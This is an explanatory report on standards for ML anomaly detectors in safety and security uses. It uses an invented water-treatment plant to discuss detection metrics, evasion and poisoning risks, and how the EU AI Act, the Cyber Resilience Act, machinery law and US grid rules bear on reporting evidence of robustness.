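# Trustworthy-AI standards for anomaly detectors in safety and security, and how to report evidence of their robustness

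## What an anomaly detector does and what can go wrong

An anomaly detector learns normal behaviour from data and flags departures from it. Banks use anomaly detectors on card payments, network operators on logins and traffic, and factories and utilities on machine readings. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". The detector learns that concept from past data, and a person sets the threshold for how much deviation is considerable.

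*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) describes the procedure for detecting anomalies that process engineers had settled on by the early 1990s. They fitted a statistical model to a period of normal operation, then measured how far each new set of readings fell from it. Neural networks, which came later, can model more complicated processes but are used in the same way.

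People rely on these detectors to protect equipment and networks, so the detectors' reliability has become a matter for standards. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists secure, robust and resilient operation among the critical elements of trustworthy AI. Robustness is how well performance holds up under faults, changed conditions or attack, and readers learn little from the word unless the writer specifies which of these it refers to.

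The following example and its figures are invented. A water-treatment plant has a detector that reads 50 channels, including tank levels, flows, pressures and pump speeds. Every 30 seconds it takes a sample, which is one reading from each channel, and decides whether to raise an alarm. The alarm alerts the operators and can also stop the pump that adds a treatment chemical to the water.

In real plants of this kind, the sensors report to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that uses the readings to control pumps and valves. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, consider an attacker who has taken over some of the sensors. The controller and the detector then receive the same false values, so one false reading can push the plant into a dangerous state and hide that state from the detector.

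### From readings to an alarm

A detector reduces each sample to one number, the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One simple way to compute the score is to use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most.

Two of the 50 channels are enough to show it: the speed of the dosing pump and the flow in the dosing line. Put both on a common scale on which 0 is the channel's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. In normal operation the two rise and fall together, so the main direction is the line on which they are equal. The detector compresses each pair of readings to a position on that line, then rebuilds the pair from the position alone. With two channels this comes to replacing both readings with their average. The score is the reconstruction error, which Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction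 Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, writes as the sum of the squared differences between the rebuilt readings x̂ and the actual readings x:

e(x) = (x̂₁ − x₁)² + (x̂₂ − x₂)² + … + (x̂_d − x_d)²

where d is the number of channels. Some made-up readings, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Pump speed | Flow | Both rebuilt as | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.02 | No |
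| −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.02 | No |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 2.00 | Yes |
| 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.02 | No |

In the third row, each reading is normal on its own, but the combination is abnormal because a pump running faster than usual should not deliver less than usual. The two channels contribute equally to the score, so the operator cannot tell from it whether the flow meter is wrong or the line is blocked. Takeishi notes more generally that a large error on one channel may stem from the behaviour of another.

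The detector misses readings like those in the fourth row. Both are far outside their usual range, but the score stays low because they agree with each other. Reconstruction error measures departure from the learned pattern but not movement along it, so the procedure Blakely describes also monitors a second statistic for position within the pattern.

The threshold of 0.5 was arbitrary. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes a more principled method, which is to fix the largest acceptable number of false alarms on validation data and then look for settings that stay within that limit. The detector in that work also waits until the error has stayed above the threshold for a set time, so a brief spike does not trigger an alarm. However, an attack also raises no alarm if its error dips below the threshold during that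 time.

### Two kinds of error

A detector can miss an attack, or it can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. The detection rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked samples, that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that trigger one.

Suppose ten normal samples score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.1, and five attacked samples score 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.0 (again made-up numbers). With a threshold of 1.2, the detector raises no false alarms but catches only two of the attacked samples. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 catches three, with a false-positive rate of 10%, and lowering it to 0.45 catches four, with a rate of 30%. No threshold removes both errors here, because one attacked sample scores lower than three of the normal ones. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives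 the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

Someone therefore has to choose a point on the curve. The alarm budget is the false-positive rate set before testing, based on how many false alarms operators can handle. The invented detector has a budget of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

A detection rate also needs a unit, either samples or attack episodes. An attack episode is one complete staged attack, counted as one trial. A ten-minute episode covers 20 samples, and a detector that flags only one of them has a detection rate of 5% by sample and 100% by episode. Blakely counts by sample and warns that the fraction of attacked samples flagged differs from the fraction of attacks detected.

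Misses and false alarms can both do harm in the water plant. In an example from Kravchik and colleagues, the detector misses an attacker's false report that a full tank is very low, and the tank overflows. A miss on the dosing line could let an overdose continue for hours. A false alarm can stop the dosing pump, and if the chemical is a disinfectant, water may leave the plant without enough of it. Raising the threshold makes false alarms less likely but misses more likely. Whether the detector can stop the pump also affects whether EU law treats it as a safety component, which is a part meant to protect health, safety or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Vassilev and colleagues say that a particular difficulty of anomaly detection is the need for very low rates of both errors, and that trying to achieve both makes the models susceptible to attack.

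### Faults, changed conditions and attacks

A high score means that the readings do not fit the learned pattern. This can happen for three quite different reasons, and the score does not show which one applies.

A fault is a failure nobody intended, such as a sticking valve or a drifting sensor. Engineers have long used standard protections against faults, such as a second sensor that measures the same quantity. A second sensor may not protect against an attacker, however. Kravchik and colleagues argue that redundant sensors usually share a location, physical protection and often a supplier, so whoever can corrupt one can corrupt the others.

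A plant that is working properly produces unfamiliar readings when its operating conditions change. *DAICS* (2020), which presents a detector for industrial control systems, gives two examples from water treatment: a larger tank, and a replacement valve with different modes of operation. Rare conditions can cause the same trouble. Blakely notes that a detector trained only on a plant's most common operating regime learns to flag the rarer ones as anomalous, so in a test it would appear to detect any attack that fell in such a period. Gradual change can make a detector useless. Kravchik and colleagues cite work on two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, where drift had this effect on a detector trained on the older data. The researchers dealt with the drift by retraining on newer data.

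An attack differs from a fault or a change in the plant because a person designs it, and may design it to evade the detector. An attacker can keep every reading within the plant's normal range, which is why Blakely distinguishes such a disturbance from a process fault. Faults are not designed to evade detection, so good results on them are weak evidence about attacks. The right response also differs. A fault needs a repair and a changed plant needs a retrained model, but retraining on data from an undetected attack would teach the detector to treat the attack as normal.

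### Evasion, poisoning and provoked false alarms

Evasion means changing inputs during operation so that the detector misses an attack. Suppose an attacker runs the dosing pump far too fast, at 4.0 on the scale used above, and falsifies the flow reading to show an average value of 0. The two channels disagree, and the score rises to 8.0. If the attacker can also falsify the speed reading, both channels can show ordinary values that agree, and the score stays near zero. Evasion therefore depends heavily on which readings the attacker can falsify. Kravchik and colleagues observe that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors may find it very hard to cause serious physical damage while evading a neural-network detector.

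Such an attacker might use poisoning, which means corrupting training data or model components so that the detector learns the wrong pattern of normal data. In the scenario Kravchik and colleagues study, the operator keeps the detector up to date by retraining it periodically on recent data that raised no alarm. The attacker shifts the falsified readings gradually, keeping each change small enough to avoid an alarm. Every retraining then moves the learned pattern closer to the planned attack, until readings that would once have raised an alarm count as normal. Vassilev and colleagues also describe poisoning attacks that alter the model itself, including through malicious code from a supplier.

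An attacker may instead want to trigger the alarm. In the invented plant, a false alarm can stop the dosing pump, so an attacker can use the protective action to disrupt the plant. Repeated false alarms could also lead operators to ignore the detector or switch it off, making another attack easier. Triggering a false alarm probably takes less skill than evasion, since the attacker only has to break the expected pattern. In the table, one channel that didn't match the others was enough. Judged by its effect, the closest category in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy is an "availability breakdown", a deliberate interference that disrupts timely and reliable access to a system's services. Like evasion, this attack uses false inputs during operation, but a test that counts only missed attacks will not find the weakness.

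### Why a detector differs from an ordinary classifier

An ordinary classifier, such as one that distinguishes photographs of cats from those of dogs, learns from labelled examples of every class. The developer can hold back some examples to measure its accuracy, and can be fairly confident that future photographs will resemble them.

A detector's developer rarely has a representative set of labelled anomalies. According to Ruff and colleagues, labelled anomalies often do not exist, and those that do usually cover too few of the ways in which things can go wrong. *Detection of Anomalies and Faults in Industrial IoT Systems by Data Mining* (2020), a study of a water purification system, concludes that it is better to model normal operation because collecting samples of every possible fault in a complex plant is almost impossible. Normal data are plentiful, so a developer can estimate the false-positive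 rate well for the conditions those data cover. But the detection rate can be measured only on attacks that the testers thought of and were able to stage.

This is worse when attackers can choose their method, as Blakely's results show. Blakely applied nine kinds of simulated attack to normal recordings from a real sodium test loop. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the second of four severity levels, the best of four classical statistical detectors flagged practically all attacked samples for seven of the nine attacks. For an attack that made the flow readings oscillate, the best detector flagged 6%. For a replay attack, which substitutes an earlier stretch of readings for the live ones, the detection rate was zero to two decimal places, and none of the neural or other detectors did better. Replayed readings are hard to detect because they are real readings from normal operation. The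 average detection rate over the nine attacks would look respectable, but an attacker could use replay every time.

A detection rate measures how well a detector performs on a particular set of attacks. It predicts performance against future attacks only if attackers choose them the way the testers did, and an attacker who has studied the detector will try to choose differently.

### Test results, robustness claims and assurance cases

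In the invented plant, testers staged 60 attack episodes designed without regard to the detector, and it caught 54. They also staged 40 adaptive attacks, which were designed with knowledge of the detector and adjusted to defeat it, and it caught 22. These test results describe only those trials, with that version of the detector and that threshold.

A robustness claim goes further by stating, in testable form, how a named version of the detector performs for a given alarm budget, operating domain and attacker model. The operating domain is the plant, modes, ranges and conditions in which the detector is claimed to work. The attacker model is a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. The 54 catches cannot support a claim about attackers who know the detector. Blakely sets the same limit on the sodium-loop figures, which describe only attacks that do not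 adapt.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The water plant's assurance case would have to cover facts that cannot be determined from any detection rate, such as how long the plant can safely run with the dosing pump stopped, and what else would catch an overdose if the detector missed it.

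## Working out which rules apply to a detector

The facts that the water plant's assurance case needs, such as what else would catch an overdose, also help to determine which laws apply to its detector. Neither the EU nor the United States has a law for anomaly detectors in general. The same software can face strict requirements in one installation and almost none in another, so someone has to classify each use. Four questions decide most cases:

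1. What does the alarm protect? A detector that protects health or physical property may be a safety component under the EU's AI Act. One that protects only networks and data usually is not.
2. What does the alarm trigger? A detector that stops a pump or a machine is more likely to count as a safety component than one that sends a message.
3. What product is the detector built into? A detector inside a machine comes under machinery law, and one sold as separate software comes under the Cyber Resilience Act.
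4. Where do people sell or use it, and who are they? EU product rules apply to anything placed on the EU market, wherever the vendor is based, and some duties depend on the operator's official status.

Which AI Act rules apply to a detector should depend mainly on its intended purpose, as its provider defines it. The provider is whoever develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name, so a plant that builds its own detector is also a provider.

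### Two routes to high-risk status

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its main technical duties on high-risk systems, including the Article 15 requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A detector that learns normal behaviour from data is almost certainly an AI system, though the provider of a very simple statistical model might dispute this. A simple alarm that triggers at a limit chosen by an engineer is not an AI system.

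Article 6 sets out two routes to high-risk status. The product route, Article 6(1), covers AI systems that are products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. It applies only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before sale. The use route, Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex matters most for detectors. It covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

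Both routes depend heavily on the term "safety component", whose definition the EU changed in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component can still qualify if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The new text defines a safety function as one that the provider intends to prevent or reduce such dangers.

The Omnibus also inserted two paragraphs into Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, convenience and quality control. Paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore cannot avoid the classification just by describing a detector as an efficiency tool.

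For infrastructure, recital 55 narrows the term "safety component" further. A recital is an explanatory passage in a law's preamble that guides interpretation but cannot override an article. Recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes safety components as systems that the infrastructure can function without, but that directly protect its physical integrity or people's health, safety and property. It gives water-pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

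High-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I products. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an article from Legal 500, notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the supporting standards appear. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which could matter to a publicly run waterworks.

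The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed guidance on classification. Parts of it may be out of date because it was published in May 2026, before the Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component. Another chapter of the draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), adds that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

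### The water-plant detector

The invented plant supplies drinking water, so point 2 of Annex III is the relevant provision. The Commission lists six safety functions that can make an AI system a safety component in infrastructure, and the detector seems to perform at least two of them. It detects situations that may lead directly to physical harm, and it triggers a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs. It probably also qualifies because its failure could be dangerous. For example, a false alarm that stops a disinfectant pump could send unsafe water to homes.

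A detector that only alerted operators would be much harder to classify. The draft's own examples point in both directions:

| AI system in the Commission's draft | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in drinking-water distribution | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Detector of anomalies in grid data, supporting decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | None |
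| Cameras, radar and drone control guarding a site's perimeter | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure |
| Detector that warns a grid control centre of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act by itself |
| Detector of anomalies in grid data, which a human operator then checks | No | It only enriches the operator's decisions |
| Monitor of an energy network's traffic for intrusions | No | It serves cybersecurity only |

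The two examples of anomaly detection on grid data are hard to reconcile. A detector that supports shutdown decisions will often do so by showing anomalies to an operator, who checks them. The operator's involvement cannot explain the difference, because the Commission states elsewhere in the draft that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III.

The draft is also inconsistent about whether a safety component has to be essential. It excludes a predictive-maintenance tool for roads partly because the road system can function without it, but Recital 55 describes safety components as things the infrastructure does not need to function. The draft itself classes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component, although the bridges can be managed without it. It compares that system to an emergency button. An alert-only detector in the water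 plant could resemble either the road tool or the bridge system.

The connection to the pump makes high-risk status much more likely, but lawyers could still disagree on several points. One is whether protecting people's health is enough to make the detector a safety component. The Commission requires a safety component to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and an overdose can harm the people who drink the water without damaging the plant. Protecting their health is probably enough, because Recital 55 mentions people's health as an alternative to physical integrity, the new definition does not mention physical integrity, and the draft treats a system that predicts sewage overflow affecting drinking water as a safety component.

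It is also disputed whether a detector built to catch sabotage is a safety component. The draft excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, an exclusion that, read literally, could cover such a detector. But the draft treats perimeter cameras as high-risk, even though they also protect a site against third parties. The case for including the water-plant detector is stronger because it raises alarms for faults as well as attacks. A vendor who described the same detector purely as a defence against cyberattacks would have a better case for exclusion.

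The Commission would also consider whether a backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. If a separate mechanical device limited the dose regardless of the controller's commands, the provider could argue that the detector was an extra precaution. That argument would be weaker for harm from a false alarm, because a device that prevents overdoses doesn't help when the alarm has stopped the pump.

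The operator's status may settle the matter before any of these points arise. The Commission would apply point 2 only to operators that a Member State has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. A court could instead find this status irrelevant, because the AI Act borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which depends on whether an asset is necessary for an essential service. Vendors may not know whether an operator has been identified as critical, since operators do not have to disclose it. According to the draft, vendors can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and buyers can demand this by contract.

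Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt some Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions. One of its conditions covers systems that detect deviations from earlier decision-making patterns, but this means human decisions, such as how a teacher grades, not sensor readings. The remaining conditions cover narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and improvements to work that a person has already finished. None of them fits a detector that scores live readings and stops a pump. A provider who uses the exemption must document the assessment before sale and register the system.

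The water-plant detector is therefore most likely high-risk if a Member State has identified its operator as critical, and the high-risk duties would then apply from 2 December 2027. If no Member State has done so, the draft guidance would place the detector outside point 2, but the provider would be relying on guidance that a court may not follow.

The plant could also change a detector's classification by buying an alert-only model and connecting its alarm to the pump. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, someone who turns a system into a high-risk one in this way takes on the provider's duties. The article as amended by the Omnibus requires the original vendor to help with documentation, known limitations and technical access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one.

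### A network detector used only for cybersecurity

Suppose a vendor sells software that learns the normal traffic on a water company's networks and reports unusual connections to security staff. The software is not connected to the pumps and cannot block traffic.

Recital 55 takes an intrusion detector that only reports suspicious traffic on a water company's network outside point 2 of Annex III, even if the company is officially critical. The Commission gives an almost identical example of an energy-network system that looks for intrusions and operates independently of the technology that controls the physical grid. The result is less certain if the software can also block traffic, because a false alarm might then cut off commands to a pump. The provider would have to consider Article 6(1b), under which a system qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.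 A detector that scores individual employees' behaviour might separately fall under Annex III, which also covers some systems that monitor and evaluate people at work.

The main product law for this detector is the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. As adopted in 2024, it puts intrusion detection and prevention systems in class II of its "important" products, the stricter of two classes. Their manufacturers need an outside assessment or a suitable European cybersecurity certificate, not just a self-assessment. They must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act does not cover software that a company writes for its own use, and it may not cover a detector offered purely as a cloud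 service.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires the detector itself to be secure, including protection against unauthorised access and a process for fixing vulnerabilities. It does not set a minimum detection rate, so an intrusion detector could meet all these requirements and still miss most attacks from someone who had studied it.

The water-plant detector can also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act if a vendor sells it. Its class depends on its core function, so marketing it as an intrusion detection tool could help take it out of the AI Act's high-risk category while putting it in class II under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the detector is high-risk under the AI Act, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, under Article 42(3), which the Omnibus added. The accuracy and robustness parts still need separate evidence.

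NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, places duties on the organisation that uses the detector. It requires medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, drinking water and digital infrastructure to manage cybersecurity risks, handle incidents and check whether their measures work. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, so they have reason to want prompt and credible alarms. For cloud providers, data centres and certain other digital businesses, a 2024 implementing regulation requires monitoring that minimises false positives and false negatives. It doesn't specify an acceptable level of either, although no single detection threshold minimises both.

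### A detector built into a machine

The last case is a hypothetical industrial press whose detector monitors motor current and vibration. When the readings depart from the normal pattern, the detector stops the press before a failing part can injure the worker beside it.

This detector is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. If it only predicted bearing wear so that the factory could avoid downtime, Article 6(1a) would probably exclude it, unless its failure would endanger someone. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, software is not a safety component just because it is inside a regulated machine.

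The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, the regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer whose detector can stop the press, or fail to stop it, should therefore consider attacks as well as faults. The regulation does not specify how many attacks a detector must catch.

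The regulation also requires third-party assessment for safety components whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning. Lawyers could disagree about whether this covers a detector that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes. One reading is that it does, because the detector's behaviour came from machine learning. Another is that it does not, because a frozen model no longer evolves. The answer also matters under the AI Act, because the product route in Article 6(1) applies only where the product needs a third-party assessment.

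Even if the press detector is high-risk, most of the AI Act will not apply to it directly. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where each sector's own law governs its products. The Commission must add requirements matching those for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Harmonised standards are European standards cited in the Official Journal, and following them gives a presumption of conformity with the law they cover. Until such standards exist for AI in machinery, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

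Between January 2027 and August 2028, the manufacturer has to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements but may not yet face the added AI requirements. A press that connects to a network will also come under the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027.

### Monitoring rules in the United States

The clearest US rule on anomaly detection concerns the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In June 2025, FERC approved CIP-015-1, which covers monitoring inside utilities' protected networks.

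The standard covers high-impact control systems and medium-impact systems that outsiders can reach through a routable connection. Utilities must collect network data from places chosen according to risk, use at least one method to detect anomalous activity, and evaluate what they detect to decide whether to act further. They must also retain the relevant data and protect it from unauthorised changes. Compliance begins on 1 October 2028 for control centres and on 1 October 2030 for other covered sites. When FERC approved the standard, it also told NERC to extend monitoring to certain access-control systems outside the protected network perimeter.

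CIP-015-1 does not require a particular detection rate, an alarm budget or tests with adaptive attacks. An auditor can check that a utility has a detection method and a rationale for where it collects data, but could not use the standard to judge whether catching 22 of 40 adaptive attacks, as the water-plant detector did, is good enough.

NERC's standards do not cover waterworks. If the invented plant were in the US and served more than 3,300 people, it would come under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018. That law requires water systems of this size to review their risks every five years, including risks to computer and control systems, but leaves the choice and performance of any detector to the operator.

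## What the EU AI Act and its draft standards require

If a Member State has identified the water plant's operator as critical, the detector is high-risk, and its provider must assess whether it complies with the AI Act before anyone uses it. Article 43 lets providers of AI systems in critical infrastructure do this assessment themselves, so no independent expert has to examine the robustness evidence beforehand. If something goes wrong later, the national market surveillance authority can ask for the provider's documents and will judge the detector largely by them. Articles 9, 11, 13 and 15 determine most of what those documents contain about robustness.

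### Article 9: setting the pass mark first

Article 9 requires a documented risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduces them until the remaining risk is acceptable. In the water plant, the risks would include an overdose that the detector misses and a false alarm that stops disinfection.

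As part of this process, Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. These thresholds are pass marks for the test, such as a minimum detection rate, and are separate from the anomaly threshold that triggers an alarm.

Setting the pass mark before testing prevents a provider from choosing one to fit the results. Suppose the provider of the invented detector decided in advance that it must catch at least 80% of the attack episodes that make no attempt to evade it and at least 70% of the adaptive ones. The detector catches 54 of 60 (90%) in the first group and passes, but it catches 22 of 40 (55%) in the second and fails. If the provider had waited for the results, it could have set the second pass mark at 50% and reported two passes.

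To meet Article 9, the provider therefore needs a risk file and a test plan that names the metrics and pass marks. The article does not mention a date for the plan, but an undated plan is weak evidence that the provider set the pass marks before it had the results.

The Act does not define "probabilistic". The word could mean that the pass mark is a rate, so 48 catches out of 60 would meet a mark of 80%. It could also mean that the provider must show, with a stated level of confidence, that the true detection rate is at least 80%, which would take a better result or more trials. The Act does not set the pass mark either. A provider could choose 50% for adaptive attacks, but it would be accepting that half of them may get through, and the risk file would have to explain what else protects the people who drink the water.

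### Article 11 and Annex IV: the technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to complete technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which small companies may supply in simplified form.

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Read literally, "all" means that a provider who ran five rounds of adaptive attacks would have to include all five reports, even if only the last result was favorable.

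The provider must also explain why the chosen metrics suit the system. The share of correct decisions would be a poor metric for a detector, because if one sample in a thousand comes from an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows how the best metric depends on which error does more harm. A video filter for children should block some acceptable videos rather than let a harmful one through, and a shop may tolerate false alerts if its system catches most shoplifters. Either error by the water-plant detector can do harm, so its provider should report both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

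Other parts of Annex IV also relate to robustness, though less obviously. The provider has to describe where the training data came from and how it selected and cleaned them. This matters more for an anomaly detector than for many other systems, because the detector learns to treat a fault or an attack hidden in the "normal" data as normal. The provider also has to state the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions. If the plant's detector has had a new model since the 100 staged attacks, the provider needs to either repeat the tests or explain why the old results still apply.

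### Article 13: telling the operator what to expect

Article 13 covers the instructions for use given to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. They must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect. They must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. Article 15(3) separately requires the instructions to declare the accuracy level and its metrics.

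The instructions for the hypothetical detector could state that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 54 of 60 staged attacks designed without regard to it and 22 of 40 that testers had adapted to it. An operator who saw only the first figure might decide that manual checks of the chemical dose were unnecessary. A new source of raw water, a replacement valve, or a channel that is off for maintenance could change these figures.

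The robustness to attacks that a deployer can expect may be quite different from the tested level, because future attackers may know more than the testers did. It is safer to report the result with what the testers knew and which readings they could change.

Instructions that describe a detector's weaknesses could also help an attacker who obtains them. To reduce this risk, the provider can give the operator a detection rate for each type of attacker and keep the details of the attack methods in the technical documentation. Authorities can request that documentation, but customers don't normally receive it.

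### Article 15: faults and attackers

Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine-learning researchers usually do. Tamponi and colleagues describe a literature that divides it into natural robustness, to noise and changed conditions, and adversarial robustness, to deliberate manipulation. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) write in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness in the Act concerns unintentional causes, while attacks come under cybersecurity.

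Article 15(4), on robustness, requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise in the system itself or in its surroundings. It gives technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. For instance, the water plant would need to decide what happens to the dosing pump when the detector loses its data feed.

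Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires the system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. A false alarm is also a mistake, so these measures should cover inputs designed to trigger one as well as inputs designed to evade detection.

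| Part of Article 15 | Suitable tests for the invented detector | Results from the 100 staged attack episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Normal operation, and attacks on the plant that ignore the detector | Caught 54 of 60 |
| Robustness to errors and faults | Drifting or frozen sensors, missing channels, a replaced valve | None |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks adapted to the detector, poisoned retraining data, provoked false alarms | Caught 22 of 40 adaptive attacks |

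The 54 catches are in the first row because those attacks targeted the plant, and detecting such attacks is the detector's ordinary job. Although they involve attackers, they are weak evidence of cybersecurity, which depends on whether someone can defeat the detector itself. None of the 100 episodes shows how the detector performs with a faulty sensor.

A change that helps with faults may make the detector weaker against attackers. For example, if a broken flow meter sets off constant false alarms, the provider might change the detector to ignore any channel that disagrees strongly with the rest. The detector would then cope better with faults, but if an attacker falsified the flow reading, the detector might discard the only disagreement that would have exposed the attack. After a change like this, the provider should repeat both the fault tests and the attack tests.

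Retraining comes under both Article 15(4) and Article 15(5). Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. A detector that retrains on recent samples that raised no alarm has such a loop, because its own decisions determine its later training data. If a sensor drifts slowly, the detector can learn to accept the drift. An attacker can exploit the same loop through the gradual poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues studied. Lawyers might disagree about whether a missed drift is a "biased output", but the provider would need to test the loop for Article 15(5) anyway.

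Under Article 42(3), a vendor may be able to meet the cybersecurity requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act. The vendor would still have a reason to run adaptive tests, because Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity that testing has established.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has prepared a draft standard for Article 15(5), CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), numbered prEN 18282.

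The draft went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies collect comments, on 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282*. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *Artificial intelligence* page lists Lithuania's comment period as 15 May to 14 July. A notice on the draft's cover states that the text may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. A provider can therefore use it to plan tests but can't yet claim to conform to a standard.

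The draft covers technical and organisational measures to keep high-risk AI systems secure throughout their life cycle. Like Article 15(5), it covers data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each of these, clause 10 has separate parts on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Here "detect" means noticing an attack on the AI system itself, not raising an alarm about the dosing line. For example, the provider could check for poisoning by testing after every retraining whether the detector still flags a fixed set of old attacks.

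The draft's definitions affect which attacks a tester includes. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that makes the system behave in a significantly different and unwanted way. A replay attack, which Blakely's detectors missed almost completely, doesn't fit this definition well because it replaces the live readings. The draft's definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A provider who tested only small perturbations would leave out replay, one of the most effective attacks on a detector.

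The introduction sets out four principles for applying the draft:

1. It applies to high-risk AI systems, and providers can also use it for other systems.
2. It addresses risks specific to AI. It complements conventional cybersecurity and does not replace requirements on matters such as data governance and human oversight.
3. Techniques are still developing and do not suit every system equally. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.
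4. Nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so the draft aims for appropriate resilience and does not guarantee protection against every attack.

The second principle excludes much of a real attack from the draft's scope. If an attacker uses a stolen password to get into the server running the detector, that is mainly a matter for conventional cybersecurity, even though the attacker could then poison the model. The third principle will probably matter a lot to providers of anomaly detectors, because researchers developed many of the best-known attacks and defences for image classifiers. It also gives a provider some room to avoid an inconvenient test, so an assessor should ask for evidence that the substitute is as demanding.

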